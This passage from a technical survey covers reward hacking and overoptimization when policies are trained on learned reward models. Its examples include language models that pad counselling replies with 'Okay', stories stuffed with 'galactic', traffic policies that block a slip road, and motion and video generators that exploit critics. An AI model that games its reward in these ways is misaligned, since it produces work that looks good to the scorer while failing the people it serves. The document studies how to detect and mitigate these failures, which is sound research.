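Keeping all the labels gave by far the best gold scores, although fitting the reward model takes longer each round. The motion example suggests why old labels stay useful. Once training removes the jittery walk, new comparisons no longer include it. A reward model fitted only to those comparisons could give jitter a high score again, and training would then bring back the jittery walk.

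Even with all the labels, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. A better reward model doesn't necessarily undo what the policy has already learned. Wolf and colleagues found that policies often failed to recover from early overoptimization if each round started from the previous round's weights, or from a mixture of old and new weights. Restarting from the original policy each round was more reliable, but it also discards useful learning.

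### Two early experiments without new labels

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues measured the value of later labels by removing them. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and a program with access to the true reward chose the winners, so human error played no part. The policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they played volleys that repeated the same moves indefinitely. The researchers attributed this to the policy moving into situations the early clips didn't cover, where the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

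A year later, for each of nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run with a full schedule of 6,800 labels and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained with continuing labels, even though they had a finished reward model from the first step. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, raising the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

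These reward models had seemed accurate on the policies they were trained with. Their predictions generally tracked the game score closely over spans of 1,000 steps, but less closely over spans of 25. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a policy can exploit badly timed rewards in some games. For instance, if a reward model gives reward just before the character picks up a key, a policy could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key without taking it.

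When the reward model kept receiving new labels during training, the researchers also saw the score drop for a time while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. But the exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

A reward model that served one policy well may therefore mislead another. During joint training, labels correct the errors that the current policy runs into, but errors elsewhere remain, and a new policy can find them because it explores differently. The same problem may also affect other scoring networks trained alongside a single policy, including some video reward models and discriminators, which learn to tell generated clips from real ones. It matters when engineers want to reuse the reward model with a larger network or a better training algorithm, but not when they need only the finished policy and can discard the reward model.

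### The retraining test

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, made this experiment into a general test of reward models:

1. Train a policy and a reward model together, collecting labels throughout.
2. Freeze the reward model.
3. Train a new policy on it, starting from random weights.
4. Measure both policies on the true reward.
5. Repeat with different random seeds.

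The reward model fails the retraining test if the new policy does much worse than the original. As in the spinning-arm experiment, comparing the two policies' predicted rewards helps distinguish exploitation from failed training.

In one experiment on HalfCheetah, the simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues had a program label 2,000 pairs of clips in 50 rounds. They varied only the amount of training between rounds, so that the original policy trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total. For each amount, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each resulting reward model.

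More training improved the original policy, but new policies trained with the resulting reward model did worse. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so nearly all the labelled clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the 8-million-step dataset helps the reward model distinguish between good runs but gives it little information about how to get from bad running to good. A new policy needs that information because it starts with random movements. Judging the reward model by the original policy's performance would have favoured the 8-million-step dataset, even though it was worse for training new policies.

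Another experiment used a 20-by-20 grid split in half by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favoured staying in the "inside" half. The original policies mostly stayed there, so few labels covered the outside half, and the reward model sometimes scored squares outside higher than any square inside. For each frozen reward model, the researchers directly calculated the best policy, with a little randomness in its moves, instead of training one. With a single network as the reward model, some of these policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to zero.

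Averaging the scores of five networks removed these failures, and every new policy did at least as well as its original. The networks' errors on unlabelled squares partly cancel, so a falsely high score is less likely to exceed the scores inside. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies, so its benefit appeared only after retraining.

More training did not cause failures in every environment. In a smaller grid, with reaching one corner as the only task, the learned reward moved further from the true reward on one standard measure after 400,000 steps, but new policies still did well. McKinney and colleagues suspect that such a simple task leaves little room for partial failure, because the original policy either finds the best route or explores too little for reward learning to work at all. All their environments have simple true rewards, so ensembles and shorter training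 may not help on harder tasks.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the retraining test on rewards that start from a formula. Their method, preference-based reward repair, begins with a reward that a person has written and adds a learned correction g. In each round, the system trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects its rollouts along with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. People compare rollouts from the two policies, and the system refits the correction to all the comparisons so far by minimising

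$$\text{loss}(r_{\text{written}}+g) + \kappa_1\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{correct pairs}}\big[g(w)^2+g(l)^2\big] + \kappa_2\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{misranked pairs}}\big[g(w)^2\big].$$

As before, w is the rollout the person preferred and l is the other one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second discourages changes to the scores of pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly and discourages raising the preferred rollout's score, so the easiest way to fit such a pair is to lower the score of the overrated one.

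Suppose the written reward gives the policy's rollout 10 and the reference policy's rollout 4, but people prefer the reference rollout. Raising the reference rollout's score above 10 would fit that preference, but the next policy would copy the reference. If the score of 10 instead drops below 4, an untried behaviour with a score of 7 now has the highest score, and the next policy tries it. In effect, the method tests overrated behaviours one after another until it finds one that people prefer to the reference. It can stop too soon. If people prefer the behaviour scored 7 to the reference, the written reward already ranks that pair correctly and does not change further, even if a behaviour with a written score of 3 would be better still. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this failure.

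They tested the method on the tomato grid and on simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin treatment for diabetes. In the traffic task, the written reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the trained policy raised it by blocking a slip road to keep others from joining the motorway. A program that used the true reward labelled between 361 and 6,241 pairs per round. After two rounds, the repaired rewards gave much better policies than every alternative in three of the tasks and matched the best alternative in traffic. A reference policy with random weights worked about as well as a sensible one. Starting from a random reward did not work in the tomato grid, so the written reward has to contain some useful information.

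Learning a reward from scratch was less stable, even with new labels in each round. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, the reward model had been trained on many pairs in which the preferred rollout visited more tomato squares. It learned to reward every visit to such a square, whereas the true reward counts only the first. The next policy stayed on a single tomato square. The policy later improved again, but stopping the labelling at that point would have left a bad one.

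To test the repaired rewards for traffic, lockdowns and insulin, the researchers used them to train new policies with different random seeds. All three rewards produced near-optimal policies. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, the traffic policies held steady and the lockdown policies improved, but the insulin policies eventually got worse.

The repair's short training rounds may explain this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes that labels are error-free and that each round finds the best possible policy for the current reward. In practice, they shortened each round's training to save time, so the comparisons covered only what a policy does after limited training, and a longer run can reach behaviour that nobody compared. They sensibly recommend training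 new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, but a reward can still pass the retraining test at one training length and fail it at another.

### Updating without new labels

New labels are expensive, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates a language reward model at every training step without them. The method, R2M, gives the reward model an additional input, the activity in the policy's last layer as the policy processes an answer. A small added module combines this input with the reward model's own representation of the text, and the module's influence grows during training.

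After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as if a person had preferred it. It then adjusts the added module and the final scoring layer to fit these pairs, with an extra term that widens the gaps between scores. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, so the updates add little computation to training.

The table shows how often language-model judges preferred the trained policies' outputs in two tasks. The middle row is for a simpler method that also learns from the reward model's rankings but takes only the text as input.

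| Reward model | Chat answers (Llama 3 8B) | Summaries (Pythia 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Updated from text only | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

When Huang and colleagues replaced the policy's internal activity with random noise, the chat result fell to 25.4%, so the activity was clearly useful. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

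However, those comparisons consist of ordinary answers, and R2M takes its training pairs from the reward model's own rankings. If an exploit gets the highest score for a prompt, R2M treats it as the preferred answer and raises its score further. In the motion example, it would pair the gliding walk with the jittery one and raise the glide's score. The additional input may sometimes change the ranking before the update, but R2M has no outside judgement of when it should. Each R2M reward model is also tied to one policy. A new policy has different internal activity, even with the same design, so engineers would probably have to refit the added module before running a retraining test.

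### What fresh labels miss

Labels can only correct exploits that people notice, and some can't be seen in a single comparison. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. By the end of training, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. In a separate run on creative writing, nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Someone comparing two replies has little reason to object to one "Okay", because the problem is the repetition, which is visible only across many replies.

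Their method, Dynalize, looks for such patterns during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and describes at most one new undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model then checks every rollout for all the listed behaviours, and Dynalize subtracts 0.5 points from the reward for each one found. It removes a behaviour from the list when none of the sampled rollouts shows it.

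The table shows the best score on an outside benchmark and the final score, after 200 training steps. The reward model's own score was higher without the penalties.

| Reward used in training | Counselling (best → final) | Stories (best → final) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 → 3.37 | 58.9 → 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 → 3.80 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

The penalties reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Some common exploits also persisted at low rates, presumably because the reward model still favoured them. For the same reason, an exploit could return once its penalty was no longer on the list, and the language model would then have to find it again.

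Rare behaviour is hard to catch by sampling. Dynalize checks 32 rollouts, two for each of 16 prompts, and adds a penalty only if a behaviour appears for at least two prompts. If the behaviour occurs independently in 1% of rollouts, a check has about a 4% chance of meeting that condition. If it occurs in 20%, the chance is 99%. Human labellers who judge random clips can also miss rare behaviour. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent an exploit that has yet to appear.

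They also tried to correct the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the earlier run's rollouts, each matching a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 comparisons, refitted the reward model and trained a new policy on it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and the new policy's exploits were mostly different from the old ones. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict this, as it was 78.5% before the refit and 78.6% after it.

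This was a single round of correction, and the new labels came from language models and the old reward model instead of psychologists. More rounds with human labels might have done better. But the result agrees with the spinning-arm and misplaced-spoon experiments, where policies were also still poor after repeated rounds of new comparisons.

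## Human motion generators trained on a learned critic

A human motion generator turns a text description or an action label, such as "jump", into a moving skeleton. For each frame, it outputs the rotation of every joint and the position of the body. Most recent generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a plausible motion remains. Different starting noise gives different motions for the same prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is the policy and each finished motion is a rollout.

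Natural movement is easy to recognise but hard to define, so it suits a learned reward. Motion is also useful for studying exploitation, because researchers can measure the results in many ways that don't depend on that reward.

### Measuring generated motion

Some measures test for one specific fault. Foot sliding means that a foot that should be planted moves across the floor, and foot floating means that it hovers above the floor. Jitter is rapid shaking, which programs estimate from the joints' acceleration or from how abruptly that acceleration changes. A motion can pass all these tests even if an arm bends in an impossible way.

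The *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID, compares a whole set of generated motions with a set of real ones. A network turns each motion into a list of features, and FID compares the two sets' means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\Big).$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, and lower is better. If real motions have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated ones have 2.5 and 0.8, FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. But FID can't identify an individual bad motion, and it doesn't measure whether motions match their prompts. If a generator produced a run for every walk prompt and a walk for every run prompt, its FID could stay the same.

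Other measures assess whether the motion fits the prompt. For action labels, researchers report how often a classifier identifies the motion as the requested action. For text, *R-Precision* uses a network trained to match motions with descriptions. The network typically ranks a motion's own description against 31 others, and top-1 R-Precision is the share of motions whose own description comes first. Random ranking would score about 3%. Real motions from HumanML3D, a standard collection of captioned recordings, score only 51%.

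Researchers also ask people which of two motions is better, but participants can judge only what they are shown. If they don't see the prompt, they can't tell that a natural-looking walk should have been a jump.

### How MotionCritic learned from people

In *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model called MotionCritic on human judgements, then used it to train a motion generator. The paper documents both steps in unusual detail.

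Ten annotators answered 18,260 questions, each showing four 2.5-second motions generated from the same prompt. MDM, a diffusion model, generated the motions for nearly all the questions. The annotators picked the most natural motion, except in 2.3% of answers, where they said that all four were good or all four bad. Each pick gives three pairs, because it ranks one motion above three others. The MDM questions yielded 52,563 pairs, with 46,740 used to fit a Bradley–Terry reward model and 5,823 to test it.

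The ten annotators were unanimous on 82% of the 312 questions that they all answered. But they did not see the prompts, and MotionCritic doesn't receive them either. It scores how natural a motion looks, regardless of what the user asked for.

MotionCritic ranked 85.1% of the test pairs correctly. On motions from FLAME, a generator trained on different data, its rankings matched those of a new human judge 81.4% of the time. The best hand-written measure, based on contact between the body and the ground, scored 71.8% and 69.8% on the two sets. These results suggest that the critic learned something general about natural movement.

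The critic's accuracy would probably be a little lower than 85.1% for people outside the study, because the same annotators supplied both training and test pairs. When Wang and colleagues split the data by annotator and refitted the critic, accuracy fell to 80.1% on MDM motions and 79.2% on FLAME motions. Accuracy also varied by action, from 94% for walking to 78% for eating.

Most of the critic's mistakes were on pairs of motions to which it gave similar scores. The gap between the two scores averaged 4.75 when the critic was right and 1.84 when it was wrong. But even a gap of 1.84 amounts to predicting that 86% of people will choose the motion the annotator rejected. The largest gap among the mistakes was 11.73, which corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to 1 against the annotator's choice. Generators can exploit such large errors if they learn to produce similar motions.

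Adding hand-written measures to the critic did not help much. A small network that combined the critic's score with acceleration, jerk and two foot-contact measures was 85.2% accurate, compared with 85.0% for the critic alone on the same data. The other measures tended to be wrong in the same cases as the critic. However, this result applies to motions from an untrained generator. Training a generator on the critic may produce new faults that the critic misses but a foot-contact measure detects.

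### Noise, slopes and invisible chairs

Wang and colleagues also tested the critic on AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings. They added random noise to the recordings, which should always lower the score. The critic reliably ranked the originals above the noisy copies at different noise levels. But random noise only makes a body shake, so the test doesn't show whether the critic can detect smooth faults such as a gliding walk.

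The same test showed that the score changes steeply and unevenly around natural motions. Wang and colleagues call this a "double-edged sword" because it lets the critic detect slight faults that people would also notice but makes training harder. They trained the generator by calculating how a small change to each part of a motion would change the score, then adjusting the generator to raise the score. This method needs the score to rise in the direction of better motion. Even if a critic ranks finished motions well, its score may rise in the wrong direction between them.

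*MotionRFT* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a reward model's scores can reveal about its slopes. One model scored the same motions in two formats, as joint rotations and as joint positions. The scores had a correlation of 0.59 across the two formats, but their slopes had a correlation of only 0.02. One reason is that joint positions leave out some information about rotation, such as how far a forearm has twisted. Testing the model's accuracy on pairs of motions would not have revealed the mismatch in slopes.

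The critic also scored some good motions in AMASS too low. The lowest-scoring recordings often seemed to defy gravity, mostly because the person was interacting with an object missing from the skeleton data. Someone sitting on a chair, for example, appears to sit in mid-air. The low score is reasonable given the critic's input, even though the motion is real. More comparisons of the same kind would not solve this, just as they would not help the reward model that lacked information about the food on a robot's spoon.

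The harm depends on which motions can replace one another. A generator that follows the label "sit" can't raise its score by walking. But it can replace sitting on a chair with squatting or sitting on the floor, which look plausible without a chair. Training could therefore remove one good way of sitting while the output still appears to match the label.

The critic gave fairly high scores to some complex AMASS motions, even though they were unlike those in its training data. It seems to underrate some new motions but not others, so engineers have to test the kinds they care about.

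### What happened during fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues trained MDM on the critic for 800 steps. The model generated motions for 12 actions, including walking, jumping, eating and throwing. At every step, the model also trained on labelled real motions, as it had before.

The researchers limited exploitation in two ways. They stopped rewarding increases above a score of 12, roughly the highest score of a real motion in the dataset. Without this cap, the generator inflated the scores of a few specific motions, which raised the average while overall performance got worse. They also added a KL penalty, but it compared the generator's output with its output at the previous step rather than with the original generator's output. This limits how fast the generator changes but does little to limit how far it moves from the original over 800 steps.

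In the results table, the foot-contact measure shows whether the body's acceleration fits the contact between feet and ground, and lower scores are better. Variety is the average difference between motions generated for the same action.

| Step | Critic score | FID | Action accuracy | Foot contact | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% | 0.00095 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 98% | 0.00086 | 2.32 |
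| 200 | 1.79 | 0.14 | 98% | 0.0010 | 2.46 |
| 300 | 2.35 | 0.14 | 98% | 0.0010 | 2.36 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% | 0.0012 | 2.63 |
| 500 | 2.61 | 0.17 | 98% | 0.0013 | 2.36 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% | 0.0013 | 2.42 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% | 0.0017 | 2.43 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% | 0.0012 | 3.04 |

Nearly four-fifths of the critic score's rise over the first 600 steps came in the first 100. During those 600 steps, FID fluctuated without a clear trend and action accuracy did not change. The critic score then jumped from 2.78 to 3.45, while FID tripled and the share of motions that the classifier did not recognise as the requested action rose from 2% to 8%. By step 800, that share was 12% and the critic score had fallen below its level at step 600.

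### Exploitation or improvement?

The change after step 600 looks like overoptimization. The critic score had its largest rise since the first 100 steps, while FID, action accuracy and foot contact all got worse.

Another possibility is that the motions improved and the other measures were misleading. FID improves as generated motions become more similar to HumanAct12, the set of real recordings used here, but those recordings have quality problems. In 120 comparisons between these recordings and the original generator's motions, people preferred the generated motion 62.5% of the time and the real one only 15.8%, so motions that differ more from the recordings could be better. Wang and colleagues also ran a separate study in which five volunteers compared motions from different stages of fine-tuning. The researchers report that quality improved consistently as training went on.

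But that study covered only five stages, probably steps 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800, since the researchers evaluated the generator every 200 steps. If so, nobody judged the motions from step 700, where the critic score was highest. The volunteers also didn't see the prompts, so they could not have noticed that more motions showed the wrong action.

The timing also counts against the idea that better motion caused the rise in FID. Between steps 0 and 600, the critic score rose by more than four points and people saw clear improvement, but FID stayed between 0.11 and 0.18. If moving away from flawed recordings caused the later jump, FID should have started rising earlier.

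The evidence best fits a generator that kept making natural-looking motions but became worse at following the label. In that case, the critic may have judged naturalness correctly. It had no information about the requested action, so it ranked a natural motion of the wrong action above a less natural motion of the right one. The growing variety at step 800 may have the same cause, since motions for one label differ more when some show another action. This is an inference from a single training run, and the classifier may have misclassified some good motions.

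### When to stop

Choosing the version with the highest critic score would have selected step 700, which had the worst FID and foot contact in the table. A better rule is to stop when a measure not used in training leaves its normal range, and keep the last version before it did.

The normal range has to come from the data. Over steps 0 to 600, FID averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the value of 0.54 at step 700 was about 15 standard deviations too high. Engineers can estimate this variation before training by evaluating the starting generator several times with different noise. They might then set these limits:

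- FID may rise to at most 1.5 times its starting value.
- Action accuracy may fall by at most one percentage point.
- Training stops after two failed checks in a row, and the engineers return to the last version that passed.

In this run, the FID limit would have been 0.195. Steps 700 and 800 fail both limits, so the rule keeps step 600. A more cautious team could choose step 400, which had 95% of the critic-score gain and the lowest FID. These limits fit a run whose results are already known, so another generator would need its own limits. The foot-contact measure would have been a poor stopping signal by itself, because it started getting worse around step 200, while people still saw improvement, and it agreed with annotators on only 65% of the original test pairs.

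Wang and colleagues warn against using the critic both to train a generator and to measure its success. A second critic fitted to the same comparisons would probably share some of the first one's errors, so it would not be a fully independent measure.

### Rewards for matching the text

Later work trained generators on how well a motion matches its description. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) scores this match with a network that converts the text and the motion into two lists of numbers and measures their similarity. Earlier methods score the finished motion and trace the effect of each change back through every denoising step. This takes a lot of memory, and the training signal almost disappears before it reaches the earliest steps. EasyTune scores the partly denoised motion after each step and updates the generator immediately.

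This makes optimisation much more effective. EasyTune raised the reward to 0.75 in about 6 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for an earlier method called DRaFT, and was the only method tested that reached 0.80 or 0.85. More effective optimisation can also reach a reward model's errors sooner. In addition, the scores of unfinished motions are only a rough guide to the final result. In later tests with a broader reward, they correlated at about 0.5 with how well the finished motion matched its text.

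Tan and colleagues show two examples of exploitation that appeared when training continued after the generator had converged. One prompt asked for a person who stands up, lifts the right foot and sets it back down, but the generated person kept lifting the foot. Another asked for a person who squats, then stands up and moves forward, but the generated person moved forward while squatting. Both motions include movements from the prompt but get their order or number wrong. The reward probably depends too little on the order of movements, which engineers could test by swapping the order of the actions in a description and checking whether the score falls.

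This problem did not appear in their user study, in which five participants judged motions for 100 prompts and preferred the fine-tuned generator's to the original's. Both results can hold, because a generator can be better on average at one stage of training and develop faults later. Tan and colleagues recommend a KL penalty and early stopping based on validation results. In their tests, the penalty brought variety across prompts slightly closer to that of real motion, but FID rose from 0.132 to 0.172. They did not count how often the two faults occurred with and without the penalty.

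Fine-tuning with EasyTune raised top-1 R-Precision from 48% to 58% for a generator called MLD, above the 51% that real motions score. A generated motion might fit its caption better than a recording does, since captions are brief and recorded people also do other things. But gains beyond 51% may only mean that the generator's motions are unusually easy for the evaluating network to recognise. The reward network and the evaluating network also learned from the same captioned recordings, so they may share mistakes.

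In the MotionRFT experiments, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a generator called HY-Motion and had a vision-language model grade rendered videos of its output. The grade rose from 53.98% to 54.42%, while top-1 R-Precision rose from 44.5% to 49.9%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the improvement looks much smaller when measured by the vision-language model, which did not learn from the same data.

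### Several rewards and physical measures

MotionRFT combines four rewards. The rewards for matching the text and for resembling the real recording for that prompt each have a weight of 1, while those for human preference and authenticity each have a weight of only 0.002. The preference reward was trained on the same comparisons as MotionCritic and was 86.1% accurate on the test pairs, compared with 85.1% for a refitted MotionCritic. The authenticity reward is meant to distinguish real motions from generated ones.

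The authenticity reward was 91.8% accurate overall but did poorly on one class. Its precision was 91.4% and its recall 99.7%, which together with the accuracy imply that this class made up about 15% of the test set and that the classifier got about half of it wrong. If real motion was the positive class, as it was in the training labels, the classifier accepted roughly half of the generated motions as real.

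Tan and colleagues checked for exploitation by measuring physical quality with programs not used in training. The table compares the original MLD generator with versions they fine-tuned using EasyTune's single reward and MotionRFT.

| | Foot floating | Jitter | Amount of movement | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real motion | 0.078 | 0.0219 | 0.0452 | 0.002 |
| Original MLD | 0.194 | 0.0101 | 0.0341 | 0.450 |
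| EasyTune | 0.169 | 0.0127 | 0.0317 | 0.194 |
| MotionRFT | 0.122 | 0.0085 | 0.0357 | 0.137 |

MotionRFT closed about 62% of the gap in foot floating between the original generator and real motion. It also increased the amount of movement, which EasyTune had reduced by 7%. That reduction is small, but it matters because video generators can also lose movement when they train on a learned reward.

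The jitter results are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues count lower jitter as better, so they treat EasyTune's increase as a slight decline in quality and MotionRFT's decrease as an improvement. But real motion has about twice as much jitter as the output of any of the generators, so EasyTune moved closer to real motion on this measure and MotionRFT moved further away. Some of the jitter in recordings may be noise from motion capture, which may not be worth copying. But a generator can also reduce jitter by smoothing away quick, natural movements, so a large change in either direction is worth investigating.

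MotionRFT changed both the rewards and the order in which training covers the denoising steps, so its better results have several possible causes. The human preference reward may have contributed little. If its scores vary about as much as MotionCritic's, a difference of one standard deviation adds less than 0.01 to the total reward. Tan and colleagues also cite the rise in this reward during training as a sign of success, although Wang and colleagues warn against using the same critic to both train and evaluate a model. The physical measures are better evidence of improvement than the preference reward.

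Fine-tuning also made the motions for each prompt more alike. On a standard measure of variety within a prompt, MLD's score fell from 2.27 to 1.62 with EasyTune and to 1.64 with MotionRFT. Variety across all prompts stayed close to that of real motion, so measuring only that would have missed the change. Tan and colleagues consider the change a natural result of matching the text more closely. They may be right if most of the lost motions were wrong. But the reward for resembling the recording also favours one person's way of performing an action over other good ways, and the variety measure can't show which motions were lost.

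### When comparisons are scarce

MotionCritic needed more than 50,000 human comparisons, and few teams can collect that many for each quality they care about. A reward model trained on very few comparisons may do little better than guessing, so there is a case for skipping it. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward network to exploit, but it can still overoptimise, and its results still depend on where the pairs of motions come from.

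In EasyTune, Tan and colleagues instead built a reward model without new human labels. For each text description, they had a network that matches texts with motions pick the ten best matches from a small random batch. If the true recording for that description was not among the ten, they treated it as the winner of a comparison and the network's top choice as the loser. After further training on these pairs, the network ranked the right motion first for 69.3% of descriptions, up from 67.6%.

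These automatic comparisons can be wrong. If two recordings both show someone walking forward, the network's choice may suit the description as well as the true recording. Labelling it the loser teaches the reward model to score a good motion too low. Tan and colleagues limit this risk by using small batches, which are less likely to contain two suitable motions, and by adjusting the settings until only about one search in 20 produces such a pair. Training was less stable with a setting that produced one in about six searches.

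The results that Tan and colleagues list in *MotionRFT* hint at a trade-off between matching the text and keeping variety. SoPo, which uses a form of direct preference optimisation, matched the text less closely than MLD with EasyTune (top-1 R-Precision of 52.8% against 58.1%) but kept more variety within each prompt (2.30 against 1.62). This isn't a controlled comparison, since the methods differ in more than whether they use a reward model.

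### A test protocol for motion

The following order puts the tests that need no training first.

1. Collect recordings of good motions that are rare or missing in the critic's comparisons, such as cartwheels, climbing and sitting on a chair. Show people each one next to a more familiar motion that suits the same request, and check whether the critic ranks the pairs as people do.
2. Alter ordinary motions in ways that should lower the score. Include smooth faults such as sliding feet as well as random noise. If the reward depends on text, also change the action or the order of events in the description.
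3. Run the four-step check on the starting generator's own motions, with wrong actions as a separate kind of failure.
4. Evaluate the starting generator several times to see how much each measure varies by chance, and set the stopping limits.
5. Train with a cap on each motion's score, and save a version at least every 100 steps. For each version, measure FID, agreement with the prompt, foot contact, jitter, amount of movement and variety within each prompt. Compare jitter and movement with real motion in both directions.
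6. Choose a version that stayed within the limits, and have people compare it with the starting generator. They should judge naturalness without seeing the prompt, then judge separately whether the motion does what the prompt asks. Also include the version with the highest critic score, and watch its highest-scoring motions.
7. Repeat the comparison on unusual prompts, preferably from a dataset that played no part in fitting the generator, the critic or the evaluating networks.

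Human comparisons on 200 different prompts have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Having five people each judge the same 40 prompts also gives 200 judgments, but shows less about how the generator handles other prompts.

The first step is the most likely to catch good new motion that the critic ranks too low. Unlike the four-step check, it also covers motions that the starting generator never makes. The AMASS test exposed the low scores for people using invisible objects in this way. Later steps are less likely to help, because motions that training has removed don't appear in the comparisons. A fall in variety is a warning, but someone still has to compare motions from before and after training to find out whether good ones were lost.

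If the critic fails the first step because its input omits the chair, engineers need to add the chair to the input. If it underrates a cartwheel because its training comparisons contained none, new comparisons that include cartwheels may be enough. Until they have fixed the problem, engineers can leave the critic's score out of the reward for the affected prompts and continue training on real recordings of those motions.

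## Video generators and simulated characters

Training a video generator on a learned reward can make it produce less movement. The people, boats and animals in its videos look sharp and steady but stop moving. Researchers call this *motion collapse*, and it happens because the reward scores still videos too high. For simulated characters that learn to move like people in recordings, the reward tends to have the opposite problem, giving low scores to good movement that the recordings don't contain.

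### Why still videos score well

Many video rewards score individual frames, for example on sharpness or how well they match the text. Stopping the movement does not lower such a score and may raise it, since moving objects are more likely to look blurred or misshapen. Other rewards penalise flicker and objects that change shape by measuring how similar neighbouring frames are, and that similarity is greatest when nothing moves. A generator can therefore improve its score either by drawing a walker's legs correctly in every frame or by keeping them still, which is much easier.

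Better rewards are hard to build. In *Video Generation Models*, a survey of fine-tuning methods, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain that reliable judgements of how a video develops over time are scarce and expensive, so developers rely on indirect measures and learned evaluators.

### The held-frame test

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, measured how strongly existing rewards favour stillness. They studied models that edit videos according to instructions. For example, if the instruction is to change the colour of a walking person's coat, the person should keep walking.

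The researchers took 120 edited videos and made three altered copies of each, all as long as the original. One copy kept every second frame and showed it twice, another kept every fourth frame and showed it four times, and the last repeated the first frame throughout. They then counted how often a reward scored an altered copy highest. Random scores would put an altered copy first 75% of the time.

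| Reward | Altered copy scored highest |
|---|---|
| Composite: instruction, similarity to the source, consistency over time | 97% |
| Same composite without consistency over time | 62% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall score | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion-quality score | 98% |
| New reward by Li and colleagues | 0% |

VideoScore and VideoReward are reward models fitted to human judgements. Their overall scores were little better than random at detecting the damage. The composite and VideoReward's motion-quality score did much worse than random because they systematically gave higher scores to the altered copies. This is surprising for a score meant to assess movement. One possible explanation is that people mark down visible faults in movement, and a still video has none.

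Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, did better only on the extreme case of fully frozen videos. On a separate set of videos, it gave the originals an average score of 5.29 out of 7 and the fully frozen copies 3.71, but it gave 5.38 to the copies that showed every second frame twice.

Twenty-five human raters had no such difficulty when they saw pairs of videos and picked the one that carried out the instruction better. They chose the original over the mildly altered copy in 96% of votes and over the more strongly altered copy in 98%. They also rejected every copy with false movement, which the researchers made by warping the first frame to follow the motion in an unrelated video. The composite matched the raters' majority choice in 32% of the 90 pairs, VideoReward's motion-quality score in 23%, VideoScore in 46% and VideoReward's overall score in 53%. The new reward matched it in 87%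 of all pairs, but in only 77% of those with false movement.

### A reward model that receives movement as an input

To build the new reward, Li and colleagues first examined the features inside an existing reward model. A simple classifier using these features could tell an original from a fully frozen copy 96% of the time, but its accuracy was only 53%, close to guessing, for the two partly held copies. So more comparisons alone might not have been enough, and fine-tuning the model on held-frame comparisons without a new input still left it unable to detect the mildest copies.

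The researchers made three changes:

- They gave the network the difference between each frame and the next as an additional input. Without it, detection of the mildest copies fell from 100% to 47%.
- They trained the network to rank originals above held-frame copies and also above copies in which they had shifted and rotated each frame at random. Without the shaken copies, the network rejected random shaking only 53% of the time, compared with 100% in the full version.
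- They added a training term that keeps the scores of ordinary edits in line with those of the old reward model. Without it, the correlation with human quality ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

The shaken copies are included because a reward that simply favours movement would be as easy to exploit as one that favours stillness. The finished reward also ranked originals above slowed or partly frozen videos in 91% to 100% of cases, across three kinds of alteration that were not in its training data.

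### From misranking to motion collapse

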